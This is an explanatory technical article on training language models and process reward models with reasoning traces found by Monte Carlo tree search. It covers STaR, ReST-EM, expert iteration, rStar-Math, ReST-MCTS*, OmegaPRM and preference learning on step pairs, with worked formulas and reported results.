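# Training language models and reward models on reasoning found by Monte Carlo tree search

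## What tree search adds to training a model on its own solutions

A language model can learn from its own solutions if the good ones can be separated from the bad. In mathematics and programming, a program can do this easily by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Researchers have used such checks to build training loops in which a model attempts many problems and is then fine-tuned on its successful attempts, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. Some versions replace plain sampling with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method from game-playing programs. The model then writes one reasoning step at a time instead of a whole solution, and the search algorithm selects which unfinished solution to continue. The scores computed during the search provide training data for both the language model and a second model that judges steps.

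Training a model on its own solutions is usually called self-improvement, even when the model gets outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the process run without ongoing human annotation, so teacher models, verifiers and reward models may all take part. In mathematics, the outside help is usually a list of correct answers.

The policy is the language model that proposes the reasoning steps and later trains on the results. A trace is a complete chain of steps from the problem to a final answer.

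### Sample, filter, fine-tune

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented the simplest form of the loop. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every problem in a training set. They discarded the traces with wrong answers, fine-tuned on the rest, and used the improved model to generate new traces, repeating the process until accuracy stopped rising. They started every fine-tuning run from the original GPT-J to guard against overfitting. Each pass of generating, selecting and retraining is called a round.

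*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applied the recipe to larger models under the name ReST-EM. A PaLM 2 model wrote 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. At most ten correct solutions per problem were kept, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% on the MATH test after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. Repeating the process therefore helped a little, presumably because a better policy produces better training data. On APPS, a set of programming problems about a third the size of the MATH training set, the second round made the model worse, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

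Training a model on its own solutions maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is a problem, y is a trace that the previous policy wrote, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong traces therefore add nothing to the sum. The training target is the previous policy restricted to its correct traces, with their relative probabilities unchanged, so it includes no trace that the previous policy would not have written.

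That leaves two gaps. One is the false-positive trace, which reaches the right answer even though some of its reasoning is wrong. CommonsenseQA, one of the test sets for STaR, offers five options per question, so random guessing is right about 20% of the time, and simple word association about 30%. Among the traces with correct answers, Zelikman and colleagues found some that only restated the question, arguing that the answer must have a certain property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore correct. Fine-tuning treats these traces the same as sound ones. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, the share of lucky answers rose, and on addition problems the written working became meaningless and learning stalled. Singh and colleagues sampled at a similar temperature with a much stronger model and still saw gains, so the damage probably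 depends on how good the initial policy is.

The other gap is that hard problems contribute nothing to training if the model never samples a correct solution to them. The final STaR model had trained on only 25% of the available problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For MATH, Singh and colleagues had at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 questions. Extra samples help slowly. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, 32 tries will all fail about 72% of the time, and if it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, they will all fail about 97% of the time. The gains from ReST-EM were accordingly largest on questions that the base model already got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

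Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalization. They showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This raised the share of usable training questions on CommonsenseQA from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, rationalization added half a percentage point. However, a model that is shown the answer can write plausible but faulty reasoning that reaches it. Singh and colleagues also tried rationalization, but dropped it because it substantially increased the number of these false-positive traces in their preliminary runs.

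### Working on unfinished solutions

Plain sampling wastes computation because it evaluates only whole solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. Then about one complete solution in 165 is correct, so finding one takes about 1,650 steps on average. If a perfect judge checked each step as it appeared, the policy could redo bad steps immediately and finish after about 17 steps on average. No such judge exists for ordinary written reasoning, and real steps are not independent. But the gap is large enough that even a mediocre estimate of which partial solutions are promising could save a lot of work. Tree search is one way to make that estimate.

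MCTS goes back to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, recount. The version for language models has no opponent. The root of the tree is the problem, each node below it is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, list the four phases that the search repeats:

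- Selection. The search walks down from the root, preferring steps with a high average score so far, with a bonus for steps that it has rarely tried.
- Expansion. At the end of that walk the policy writes one or more candidate next steps, which become new nodes.
- Evaluation. A new node needs a first estimate of its worth. Either the policy continues from it to a final answer (such a continuation is a rollout) and a program checks the answer, or a trained model predicts how well things will go.
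- Backpropagation. The result travels back up the path and updates the visit count and the average score of every step on it.

A step's running score is called its Q-value, and different systems use different formulas to calculate it. After many repetitions, most of the computation has gone into the branches that repeatedly led to good results.

The trained model in the evaluation phase is a reward model. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step or partial solution. A PRM can therefore guide a search before a solution is complete. Tian and colleagues treat predicting the eventual reward from a given point and judging whether the latest step is correct as separate tasks. Other papers use a single model for both, which some of them call a value model.

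In principle, tree search helps with both gaps in the simple recipe. On a hard problem, it extends the most promising partial solutions instead of starting from scratch each time. It can also score a step using many continuations, so a mistake that once led to the right answer by luck should lead to wrong answers in most of the others.

### A stronger player to copy

Search alone improves a single answer without changing the model. The idea of training the model on what search finds comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this method expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The "expert" was a slow, fairly strong tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose a move immediately, without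 looking ahead.

In each round the apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches each position, and a new apprentice trains to imitate what the search found. The new apprentice then guides the search toward promising moves, which makes the next expert stronger.

In Hex, the network learned from the search and then improved it. After several batches of training data, the network played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the same network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The guidance made the search about twice as slow, so a fair comparison is an unguided search with double the simulations, which won only 56% of games against the ordinary one. Later networks comfortably beat the searches from earlier in training.

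Anthony and colleagues also write that the speed of learning is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and by how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns. The apprentice therefore learns nothing from a round once search no longer improves on the policy alone. Seen this way, ReST-EM is expert iteration with a very weak expert, the policy plus a filter. Singh and colleagues make this comparison themselves and suggest trying search next.

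AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, ran the same kind of cycle on a far larger scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one network with two outputs: p, a probability for every move, and v, a forecast of the result. Before each move in training, a search of 800 simulations draws on both outputs and ends with its own distribution over moves, π, based on how often it tried each one. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends, and the rules then fix the result z as 1, 0 or −1. Training lowers the loss

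l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The third keeps the network's weights θ small. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training. It lost none of the 100 games in their match.

In the language-model loop, the policy plays the role of p and the process reward model roughly that of v. Silver and colleagues note that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors in v tend to cancel, whereas a conventional chess search carries the largest error up to the root. This is relevant to reward models generally, but averaging does little to correct a model that overrates the same kind of step everywhere.

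### What a Go program has and written reasoning lacks

AlphaZero used perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game, and set the probability of every illegal move to zero. A language model has no comparable check to exclude an invalid line of algebra. The line goes into the tree like any other, and some of the rollouts below it may still reach the right answer.

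A finished game of Go has a definite result. The known answer to a mathematics problem is nearly as clear a signal, although it checks only the last line of the solution. Feedback on other tasks is vaguer. In a later survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that tree search is most effective where a checker can reliably verify the end result or a reward model separates good from bad very accurately. Their main examples are mathematics and programming.

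A language model also has far more possible moves than a game player. A Go player has at most 362 options (361 points on the board and a pass), and a program can consider them all. A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a large vocabulary, and a reasoning step may run to dozens of tokens, so there are too many possible next steps to list. The search considers only the few steps that the policy generates and can miss good ones, whereas the search in the Hex experiments tried every available move at the root at least once. Search widens the set of problems that the loop can learn from, but the steps that the policy can propose still limit that set.

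Training data is scarcer as well. AlphaZero generated 44 million chess games from the rules alone. A reasoning loop needs problems, preferably with answers, and a policy that can already solve some of them. Zelikman and colleagues could not start the loop with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

Researchers soon applied the idea to language models anyway. By early 2022, Polu and colleagues had used expert iteration for formal theorem proving. In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced TS-LLM, which searches over text one token or one sentence at a time. Wei and colleagues credit it with helping to establish the repeated loop of search and training. In 2024, Tian and colleagues at Tencent introduced AlphaLLM, whose steps vary from a few tokens to several sentences. ReST-MCTS*, from the same year, uses a trained value model to score each partial solution as a whole. rStar-Math,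 from the start of 2025, trains a process reward model to rank better steps above worse ones.

Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification has the same structure. It is a proposal from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. In the amplification step, a person works with many copies of the current AI assistant, splits a hard question into parts, hands them out and assembles the replies. This team is slower than a single assistant but more capable. In the distillation step, researchers train a new, fast assistant to imitate the team. The new assistant then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Christiano compared the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, but the two differ greatly in how results are judged. A game of Go has a winner, whereas Christiano had in mind questions with no answer key, and he relied on the person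 in the team to keep each generation of assistants on course. A standing worry about the proposal is that small errors might grow from one generation to the next.

### The loop in steps

Two sources of judgment run through the tree-search loop. A known answer is as good as certain, but it covers only the end of a trace. A learned score covers every step and can be wrong. STaR and ReST-EM use no learned score anywhere. The systems with tree search differ in detail, but for problems with known answers the common pattern is this:

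1. Researchers collect problems together with their correct final answers.
2. The policy proposes steps and the search grows a tree for each problem. Here the learned score enters: the process reward model, if the system already has one, steers the search towards some branches and away from others.
3. Rollouts continue to a final answer, and a program compares it with the known answer. The outcome flows back into the Q-value of every step on the path. Some systems blend the reward model's own estimates into the same Q-values.
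4. A selection rule chooses traces for training. The known answer removes those that end wrongly; Q-values or a reward model then rank the remainder. AlphaLLM leans further towards the learned side and takes the trace that its reward models score highest.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the policy to produce traces like the chosen ones. No fresh check takes place at this point, so any false-positive trace that got through step 4 is now something to imitate.
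6. The reward model trains on the same trees, with step scores as its targets. These scores derive from the known answers, but the old reward model helped to decide which branches the search explored and so which steps have scores at all.
7. The new policy and the new reward model replace the old ones, and the next round starts again from step 2.

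## How the search builds a tree and scores each step

Building a tree search for reasoning requires deciding how much text to put in each node and how to use a path's outcome to score each of its steps.

### How much text goes into a node

A language model writes one token at a time, so the most direct way to build a tree is to branch at every token. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called TS-LLM and compared this approach with branching at every sentence. A token tree can include every possible text, because a program can list the whole vocabulary, but it becomes very deep. For one token-level task, TS-LLM allowed 50 candidates per node and 64 levels. A sentence tree is shallower. For the word problems in GSM8K, TS-LLM allowed 6 candidates per node and 8 levels, which still makes about 1.7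 million possible paths. However, the search can choose only among sentences the policy has generated, and TS-LLM adds no new ones to a node after expanding it.

Sampling too few candidates per node can lower accuracy a lot. Game24 is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. One version of the TS-LLM search solved 43.8% of the puzzles with up to 6 candidates per node, 71.3% with up to 20 and 80.7% with up to 50. The policy was the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each time. It could produce the necessary steps, but often didn't within six samples.

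Branching inside a reasoning step seems to gain little. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found that branches starting at random points within a step were much more alike than branches starting at a step boundary. It also found that a search that branched only between steps came close to the accuracy of a token-level search, with less overhead. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in a series of actions. It found that training them with trees of tokens or sentences gave worse results than training with trees of whole agent steps or the same kind of training with no tree.

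Nodes can also be longer than a sentence. In AlphaLLM, a node ends at the end of a line on GSM8K. On MATH, the model tends to insert line breaks between fragments with little content, so a line must also contain a formula to end the node. With these longer nodes, Tian and colleagues scored 45.4% on MATH in 2024 with an average of 148 nodes per tree, compared with 44.1% and 198 nodes when each sentence was a node. Wei and colleagues describe trees with even longer nodes, each a complete solution. These trees are small, but the feedback covers only the solution as a whole.

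Giving every node the same number of candidates is also wasteful, because some steps are almost forced and others determine the rest of the solution. Tian and colleagues therefore gave a node more children when the estimated values of its children differed strongly from its own, and fewer when every continuation looked about equally good. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.5% to 84.9%, the largest gain from any single component they tested. Merging near-identical steps to avoid exploring the same idea twice added another half a percentage point. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) presents a method that branches only where a check indicates it is necessary and otherwise continues in a single line. The most reliable version cut running time by 75–85% with negligible loss of accuracy, although the method depends heavily on the check being right.

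*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes each node a single reasoning step with Python code that carries it out. Its trees are at most 16 steps deep, and the policy normally generates eight candidates for each step.

### Choosing a branch and passing the result back

To choose among the candidates, rStar-Math uses a standard formula called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees:

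UCT(s) = Q(s) + c · √(ln N_parent / N(s)), where Q(s) = q(s) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited step s, and N_parent is the same count for the node above it. The total q(s) starts at zero. When a rollout ends in the correct answer, q increases by 1 for every step on its path, and when it ends in a wrong answer, q decreases by 1 for each of those steps. Q(s) is the average result of the rollouts through s, between −1 and 1. If a share p of them succeeded, Q is 2p − 1, so a Q-value of 0 means half succeeded.

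The square-root term is a bonus for rarely tried steps. It shrinks each time the search visits the step and grows slowly while the search visits other steps under the same parent. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose that eight rollouts have passed through a node with two possible next steps, A and B. Five went through A, and four of those ended correctly. Three went through B, and one of those ended correctly. Then

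Q(A) = (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6

Q(B) = (1 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.33

With c = 1.4, the scores are

UCT(A) = 0.6 + 1.4 · √(ln 8 / 5) ≈ 0.600 + 0.903 ≈ 1.50

UCT(B) = −0.33 + 1.4 · √(ln 8 / 3) ≈ −0.333 + 1.166 ≈ 0.83

The search therefore continues from A. B has the larger bonus, but not enough to offset its poor results. Guan and colleagues set c to 2 to encourage exploration, which gives 1.89 for A and 1.33 for B and leads to the same choice. B would score higher only if c were about 5 or more. The search can still return to B later. With the original c, if the next three rollouts through A all ended wrong, A would drop to 0.77 and B would rise to 0.92 without being visited again.

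Every step on a path gets the same +1 or −1, regardless of which step was responsible for the result. A sound second step loses a point if the rollout goes wrong at the ninth step, and a bad step gains a point if a later step corrects it. Averaging over many rollouts corrects for this only if the rollouts continue in different ways.

### What running the code proves

In rStar-Math, the policy writes each candidate step as a Python comment that explains the step, with code below it that does the calculation. Before scoring the step, rStar-Math runs this code together with the code from all earlier steps on the path. If the code fails to run, rStar-Math does not add the candidate to the tree.

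The filter removes steps with broken syntax, undefined variables or calls to functions that do not exist. Having Python do the arithmetic also prevents many mistakes that a language model would make in prose. But code that runs can still compute the wrong thing. If a problem asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, a step that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 9 runs without error and returns 45, when the right answer is 100. Python also ignores comments, so the filter does not check the explanation written in them or whether it matches the code.

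In one example from Guan and colleagues, the policy set up an equation with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and spent three steps on an approach that would have led to a wrong answer. Those steps passed the code check. On another branch, the policy dropped the approach at the fourth step and found a simpler one that worked. The code check verifies only that each step executes, although Guan and colleagues call their traces "step-by-step verified". The evidence that a step is good comes from its Q-value, which depends on the final answers.

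### A starting score from the reward model

In the first two rounds of rStar-Math, every new step starts with a total of zero, so the search has no information about a step until a rollout passes through it. From the third round on, rStar-Math's process reward model, called the process preference model (PPM), supplies the starting total. It takes the problem and the partial solution up to the new step and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Guan and colleagues waited until the third round because they had no PPM at first, and the one from the first round was not accurate enough.

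Rollouts then update the total as before. The prediction is added to the total only once, so its influence on the Q-value fades as visits accumulate. If the PPM gives a step 0.8 and half of the step's rollouts succeed, the Q-value is 0.2 after four rollouts and 0.05 after sixteen. A bad prediction can do more harm by affecting which branches the search explores, because a step that starts with a low total may get few visits or none, leaving few or no results to correct the prediction.

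While the system generates training data, a program scores each final answer +1 or −1 against the known answer, even in the later rounds. The PPM's learned score can send the search down the wrong branch, but it does not affect how final answers are scored.

A general-purpose language model can provide starting scores by rating each partial solution, which avoids training a value model. Feng and colleagues compared this with a trained value model, using the same Llama 2 policy and a simpler search. The search solved 21.0% of the Game24 puzzles with ratings from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than Llama 2, and 64.8% with a value model trained from Llama 2. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, 45.8% against 52.5%.

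### Scoring progress as well as correctness

A Q-value in rStar-Math measures how often a step leads to success, wherever the step stands in the solution. If every rollout from the first step succeeds, that step already has a Q-value of 1. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, wanted a score that also rises as the solution nears its end. They call it the quality value of a partial solution and define it one step at a time, starting from v_0 = 0:

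v_k = max(v_(k−1) + w_k, 0)

w_k = (1 − v_(k−1)) · (1 − 2r_k) / (m_k + 1)

Here r_k is 0 if step k is correct and 1 if it is wrong, the reverse of the usual convention for rewards. The reasoning distance, m_k, is the smallest number of further steps the policy needs to reach the correct answer. The term 1 − v_(k−1) is the value still to be gained, and dividing it by m_k + 1 spreads it evenly over the remaining steps. A wrong step makes the factor 1 − 2r_k negative, so the value falls.

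For a solution of three steps, the values come out as follows. The last row replaces the correct third step with a false one.

| Step | r | m | w | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, correct | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3, correct | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3, false | 1 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The false third step leaves m at 1 because the policy still needs one correct step to finish. In a correct solution with K steps, step k has the value k/K. Zhang and colleagues say that the value reflects the probability of being correct, but it measures progress at least as much. In the table, the partial solution ending in the false third step scores 1/2, more than the correct first step, which scores 1/3. The formula does rank a correct step above a false one when both continue the same partial solution, and the search makes that comparison most often.

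During the search, neither r nor m is available, since both depend on which paths eventually reach the correct answer. A trained value model predicts v directly from the text of the partial solution. The initial version came within 0.1 of the target on 69.3% of test samples. The search then works like this:

1. It walks down from the root with a rule much like UCT, with the quality value in place of the average result.
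2. At the end of the path the policy writes new steps, three by default, and the value model scores each one.
3. From the best of them the policy continues for up to two more steps, keeping the highest-scoring option each time. The search averages the best value it meets on the way with the step's own score, so a step at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.6 moves to 0.5.
4. Each node further up takes the average value of its children, weighted by their visits.

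The search stops when a partial solution reaches a value of 0.9. Before expanding a node, it also prompts the policy to check whether the solution is complete, because the value model does not reliably recognise a finished solution with a wrong answer.

ReST-MCTS* thus uses the known answer later than rStar-Math, where it determines the result of every completed rollout and so guides the search. In ReST-MCTS*, only the value model guides the search, and a program, or in some cases GPT-4, compares the finished answers with the known one afterwards. Zhang and colleagues then compute r, m and v for the steps on or next to a correct path, counting a step as correct if at least one path through it reaches the right answer. The search takes less compute because it need not finish every path, but if the value model scores a branch wrongly, nothing corrects the error until the search is over.

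### Finding the first wrong step

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, built a tree to find mistakes, so that a process reward model could learn to recognise them. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong final answer and searches for the first faulty step.

To test a point in the solution, the algorithm cuts the text off there and has the policy complete it several times. The point's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer, so two correct out of three give 0.67. If at least one completion is correct, OmegaPRM treats everything up to that point as correct. If none is correct, the error probably lies before that point.

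Earlier methods ran this test after every step, which takes k · M rollouts for M steps and k completions per test. OmegaPRM uses binary search instead. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that should contain the error, and repeats, which takes about k · log₂ M rollouts. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the test after step 4 gives 0.25, so the error must come later. The test after step 6 gives 0.5, and the test after step 7 gives 0, so step 7 is the first wrong one. This search took three tests, while testing each step in order would have taken seven.

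Luo and colleagues used eight completions per test and cut each solution into roughly 16 pieces, without regard to where sentences end. At that size, binary search needs about 32 rollouts per solution instead of 128. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, also keeps the rollouts from each test and searches the wrong ones for further errors. It prefers short rollouts that failed from a point where most others succeeded, because these contain mistakes the policy could have avoided. UCT in rStar-Math instead favours branches that tend to succeed. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million data points, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search alone reduces the tests per solution by only a factor of four, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

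The method assumes that a sound beginning always produces at least one correct completion and that a faulty one never does, but neither is guaranteed. If the policy can finish a hard problem from a correct partial solution only 10% of the time, all eight completions will fail about 43% of the time. The binary search then moves into the wrong half and cannot return. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the policy, and they acknowledge that the remaining labels are noisy.

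### What more rollouts buy

Each rollout is scored only as right or wrong, so a reliable estimate takes many of them. If the true success rate from a step is p, the rate measured from n independent rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for 8 rollouts, 0.13 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. On the Q-value's scale of −1 to 1, these errors are twice as large.

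Eight rollouts are too few to give strong evidence that step A is better than step B. Five of them ended correctly, and four of those went through A. If the two steps were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to A about 29% of the time. The results are still good enough for choosing where to search next, since later rollouts can correct the choice.

rStar-Math usually runs 16 rollouts per problem, and these have to cover the whole tree. If all eight candidates for the first step pass the code filter, each gets two rollouts on average. Without a starting score from the PPM, a Q-value based on two rollouts can only be −1, 0 or 1. Many deeper steps will get only one visit. Guan and colleagues warn that too little exploration produces spurious Q-values, such as high ones for mediocre steps. They found that the Q-values from their first round, which used only eight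 rollouts per problem, were unreliable.

Rollouts within a search tree are also not independent. As results come in, the search sends more rollouts to the better branches below A, so Q(A) tends to rise even though A has not changed. Q(A) therefore measures how well the search does from A, unlike the scores in OmegaPRM, which measure how well the policy does on its own.

The search takes a lot of compute. Running 16 rollouts on each of 747,000 problems comes to about 12 million rollouts per round. In the first round, Guan and colleagues used a 236-billion-parameter model as the policy, and generating the data took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs, even with half as many rollouts and fewer candidates per step. With their own 7-billion-parameter policy, a round took three days on 60 smaller A100s. The fourth round, in which they ran 64 or 128 additional rollouts on unsolved problems, took a week.

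Using a smaller model for rollouts can reduce the compute they need. In AlphaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model completes solutions begun by a 70-billion-parameter policy. Tian and colleagues measured 85.9% on GSM8K with one rollout per evaluation, 86.5% with four and 86.7% with eight, and attribute the improvement to less noisy scores. They settled on four, since going from four to eight gained only about three questions on a test of 1,300. Using the small model introduces some bias, because the scores depend on which solutions it can finish.

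Replacing most of the rollouts with a value model also saves computation, but the search is still slower than plain sampling. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that their search took 108 seconds per question and reached 41.5% accuracy on MATH, while sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer took 41 seconds and reached 37.0%.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the task. Feng and colleagues compared tree search with plain sampling at similar numbers of generated tokens, using an outcome reward model to weight the votes among the sampled solutions. On GSM8K, sampling scored 52.3% with about 500 tokens per problem, and a tree search scored 51.9% with 561. On Game24, the same search scored 63.3% with 412 tokens, and sampling scored 50.6% with 684. A bad first move in Game24 can make the puzzle unsolvable, which may be why choosing steps carefully helps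 more there.

A larger search budget does not always help, either. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of a standard AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K levelled off and then fell as the token budget grew. One possible cause is noise in the learned scores. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) reports that always taking the highest-scoring candidate can lead to a dead end even when a workable step is available, and that the risk depends on the search's width and depth.

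## Turning the tree into training data for the language model

A finished search tree contains traces that reached the right answer, traces that went wrong, and many steps that the search scored once or twice and then abandoned. A language model trains on plain sequences of text, so researchers have to choose which parts of the tree to turn into examples. Most systems keep either one or two traces per problem or pairs of competing steps. A few try to keep the search itself, including its mistakes.

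### Copying the best traces

In rStar-Math, Guan and colleagues average the Q-values of the steps in each trace that reached the known answer, then train the policy on only the two traces per problem with the highest averages. They drop problems with no correct trace. They also drop synthetic problems for which fewer than half of the traces were correct, because GPT-4 supplied the answers to the synthetic problems and some of its answers are wrong.

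The policy then learns the chosen traces by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the problem, y_t is the next token of the trace and y_<t is everything before it. The loss contains no Q-values, so once a trace is in the training set, its tokens have the same weight whether its steps had an average Q-value of 0.9 or 0.3.

Averaging Q-values can raise a trace's score just because it has more easy steps near the end. The last step of a correct trace always has a Q-value of 1, and the steps just before it are usually close to 1. If a trace has Q-values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and the policy splits the last step into two easy ones, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7 although the reasoning is the same. The two best traces may also share most of their steps, which reduces the variety of the training data.

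Guan and colleagues tested the selection by fine-tuning the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on three datasets. The third-round policy wrote the traces for all three, and each contained up to two correct traces per problem. For the first dataset they took random correct samples. For the second, they used rejection sampling: they drew 32 samples per problem and had an outcome reward model rank them. The third came from the fourth-round tree search. These were the accuracies, in per cent, at the start of 2025:

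| Training data | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Olympiad Bench | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correct samples | 72.4 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 87.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 73.4 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 50.8 | 89.3 |
| Tree search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 89.7 |

Search gave the best result on MATH by five points. It tied with rejection sampling on AMC, a set of American competition problems, and the two were almost level on GSM8K. The doubled score on AIME, a harder competition, reflects four more problems solved out of 30. The policy that wrote all these traces had scored 75.8% on MATH, so the base model ended up weaker than the policy when trained on its plain samples and stronger when trained on its search results.

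Guan and colleagues attribute the advantage to checking every step, but the search also used much more computation than drawing 32 samples. In the fourth round, it generated 16 candidates per step and grew two trees per problem, in addition to the extra rollouts for unsolved problems. As a result, the training set included correct traces for 80.6% of the Olympiad-level problems. Drawing 32 plain samples probably solves fewer of them, so the model trained on search results may have done better because it saw more hard problems, regardless of the quality of the individual steps.

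### Learning from pairs of steps

Imitation makes good traces more likely but doesn't directly make bad ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In a search tree, the two texts can be alternative next steps after the same partial solution.

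In the worked tree from the previous section, step A had a Q-value of 0.6 and step B one of −0.33, which gives the pair "A over B". If s is the partial solution before them, the loss for this pair is

L = −log σ(βh)

h = log [π(A | x, s) / π_ref(A | x, s)] − log [π(B | x, s) / π_ref(B | x, s)]

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how far the policy may move from the reference model.

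At the start of training the two models are identical, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.10. Then h is about 0.98, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.645. The loss depends only on h, so it also falls if both steps become less likely, as long as B's probability falls by a larger proportion. DPO therefore does not guarantee that the policy will write the better step more often.

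*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) trains on such pairs. The method pairs the candidate steps with the highest and lowest Q-values at each depth of the tree and discards the rest, so a tree ten steps deep yields ten pairs. The Q-values combine the correctness of the final answer with the policy's own estimate of whether a partial solution is right.

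Q-values from a short search are noisy, so Xie and colleagues also adjusted the loss according to how often the search had visited each step:

L = −(1 − α) log σ(βh) − α log σ(−βh), where α = N(B) / (N(A) + N(B))

In the worked tree, A had five visits and B had three, so α is 0.375. The loss is lowest when σ(βh) is 0.625, and training stops strengthening the policy's preference for A at that point. If the search had visited A fifty times instead of five, α would be about 0.06 and the policy would learn a much stronger preference for A.

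### Why fresh pairs might matter

After each update, Xie and colleagues ran new searches with the latest policy instead of reusing the first trees. They support this with a simplified model in which a problem has one best response and n worse ones. DPO lowers the probability of a bad response only if that response appears in a pair. Suppose the pairs come from a fixed source that makes a certain mistake with probability at most ε, while the current policy makes it with probability at least c. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2εM over M rounds, some policy fits all the pairs perfectly but still gives the best response a probability of at most 1 − c. If the pairs always come from the latest policy, its remaining mistakes keep appearing in the data. In this model, after more than n + 1 rounds, a policy that fits all the pairs must give the best response a probability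 of 1.

The result assumes that every label is correct and that training reduces the loss to zero. For written reasoning, n is also larger than any possible number of rounds, because a mistake can take countless forms. The proof shows how old data can miss new mistakes, but it gives little indication of how much fresh data will help in practice.

Fresh step pairs improved on pairs from the initial policy for some tasks, but hardly at all for others. Xie and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, already fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and programming problems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this starting model scored 60.6%. Training on pairs from the initial policy alone raised the score to 70.8%, and training on fresh pairs raised it to 76.4%. On MATH, pairs from the initial policy gave 31.9% and fresh pairs 32.2%. Xie and colleagues attribute this small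 difference to the starting model having already seen a lot of similar mathematics. A drawback of fresh pairs was that validation accuracy rose and dipped in cycles during training.

The main gains, from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH, required worked solutions from the datasets during the search. Without them, the scores were 80.7% and 32.2%. The solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. When the policy judged its own MATH solutions without an example answer, it distinguished correct from incorrect ones no better than chance.

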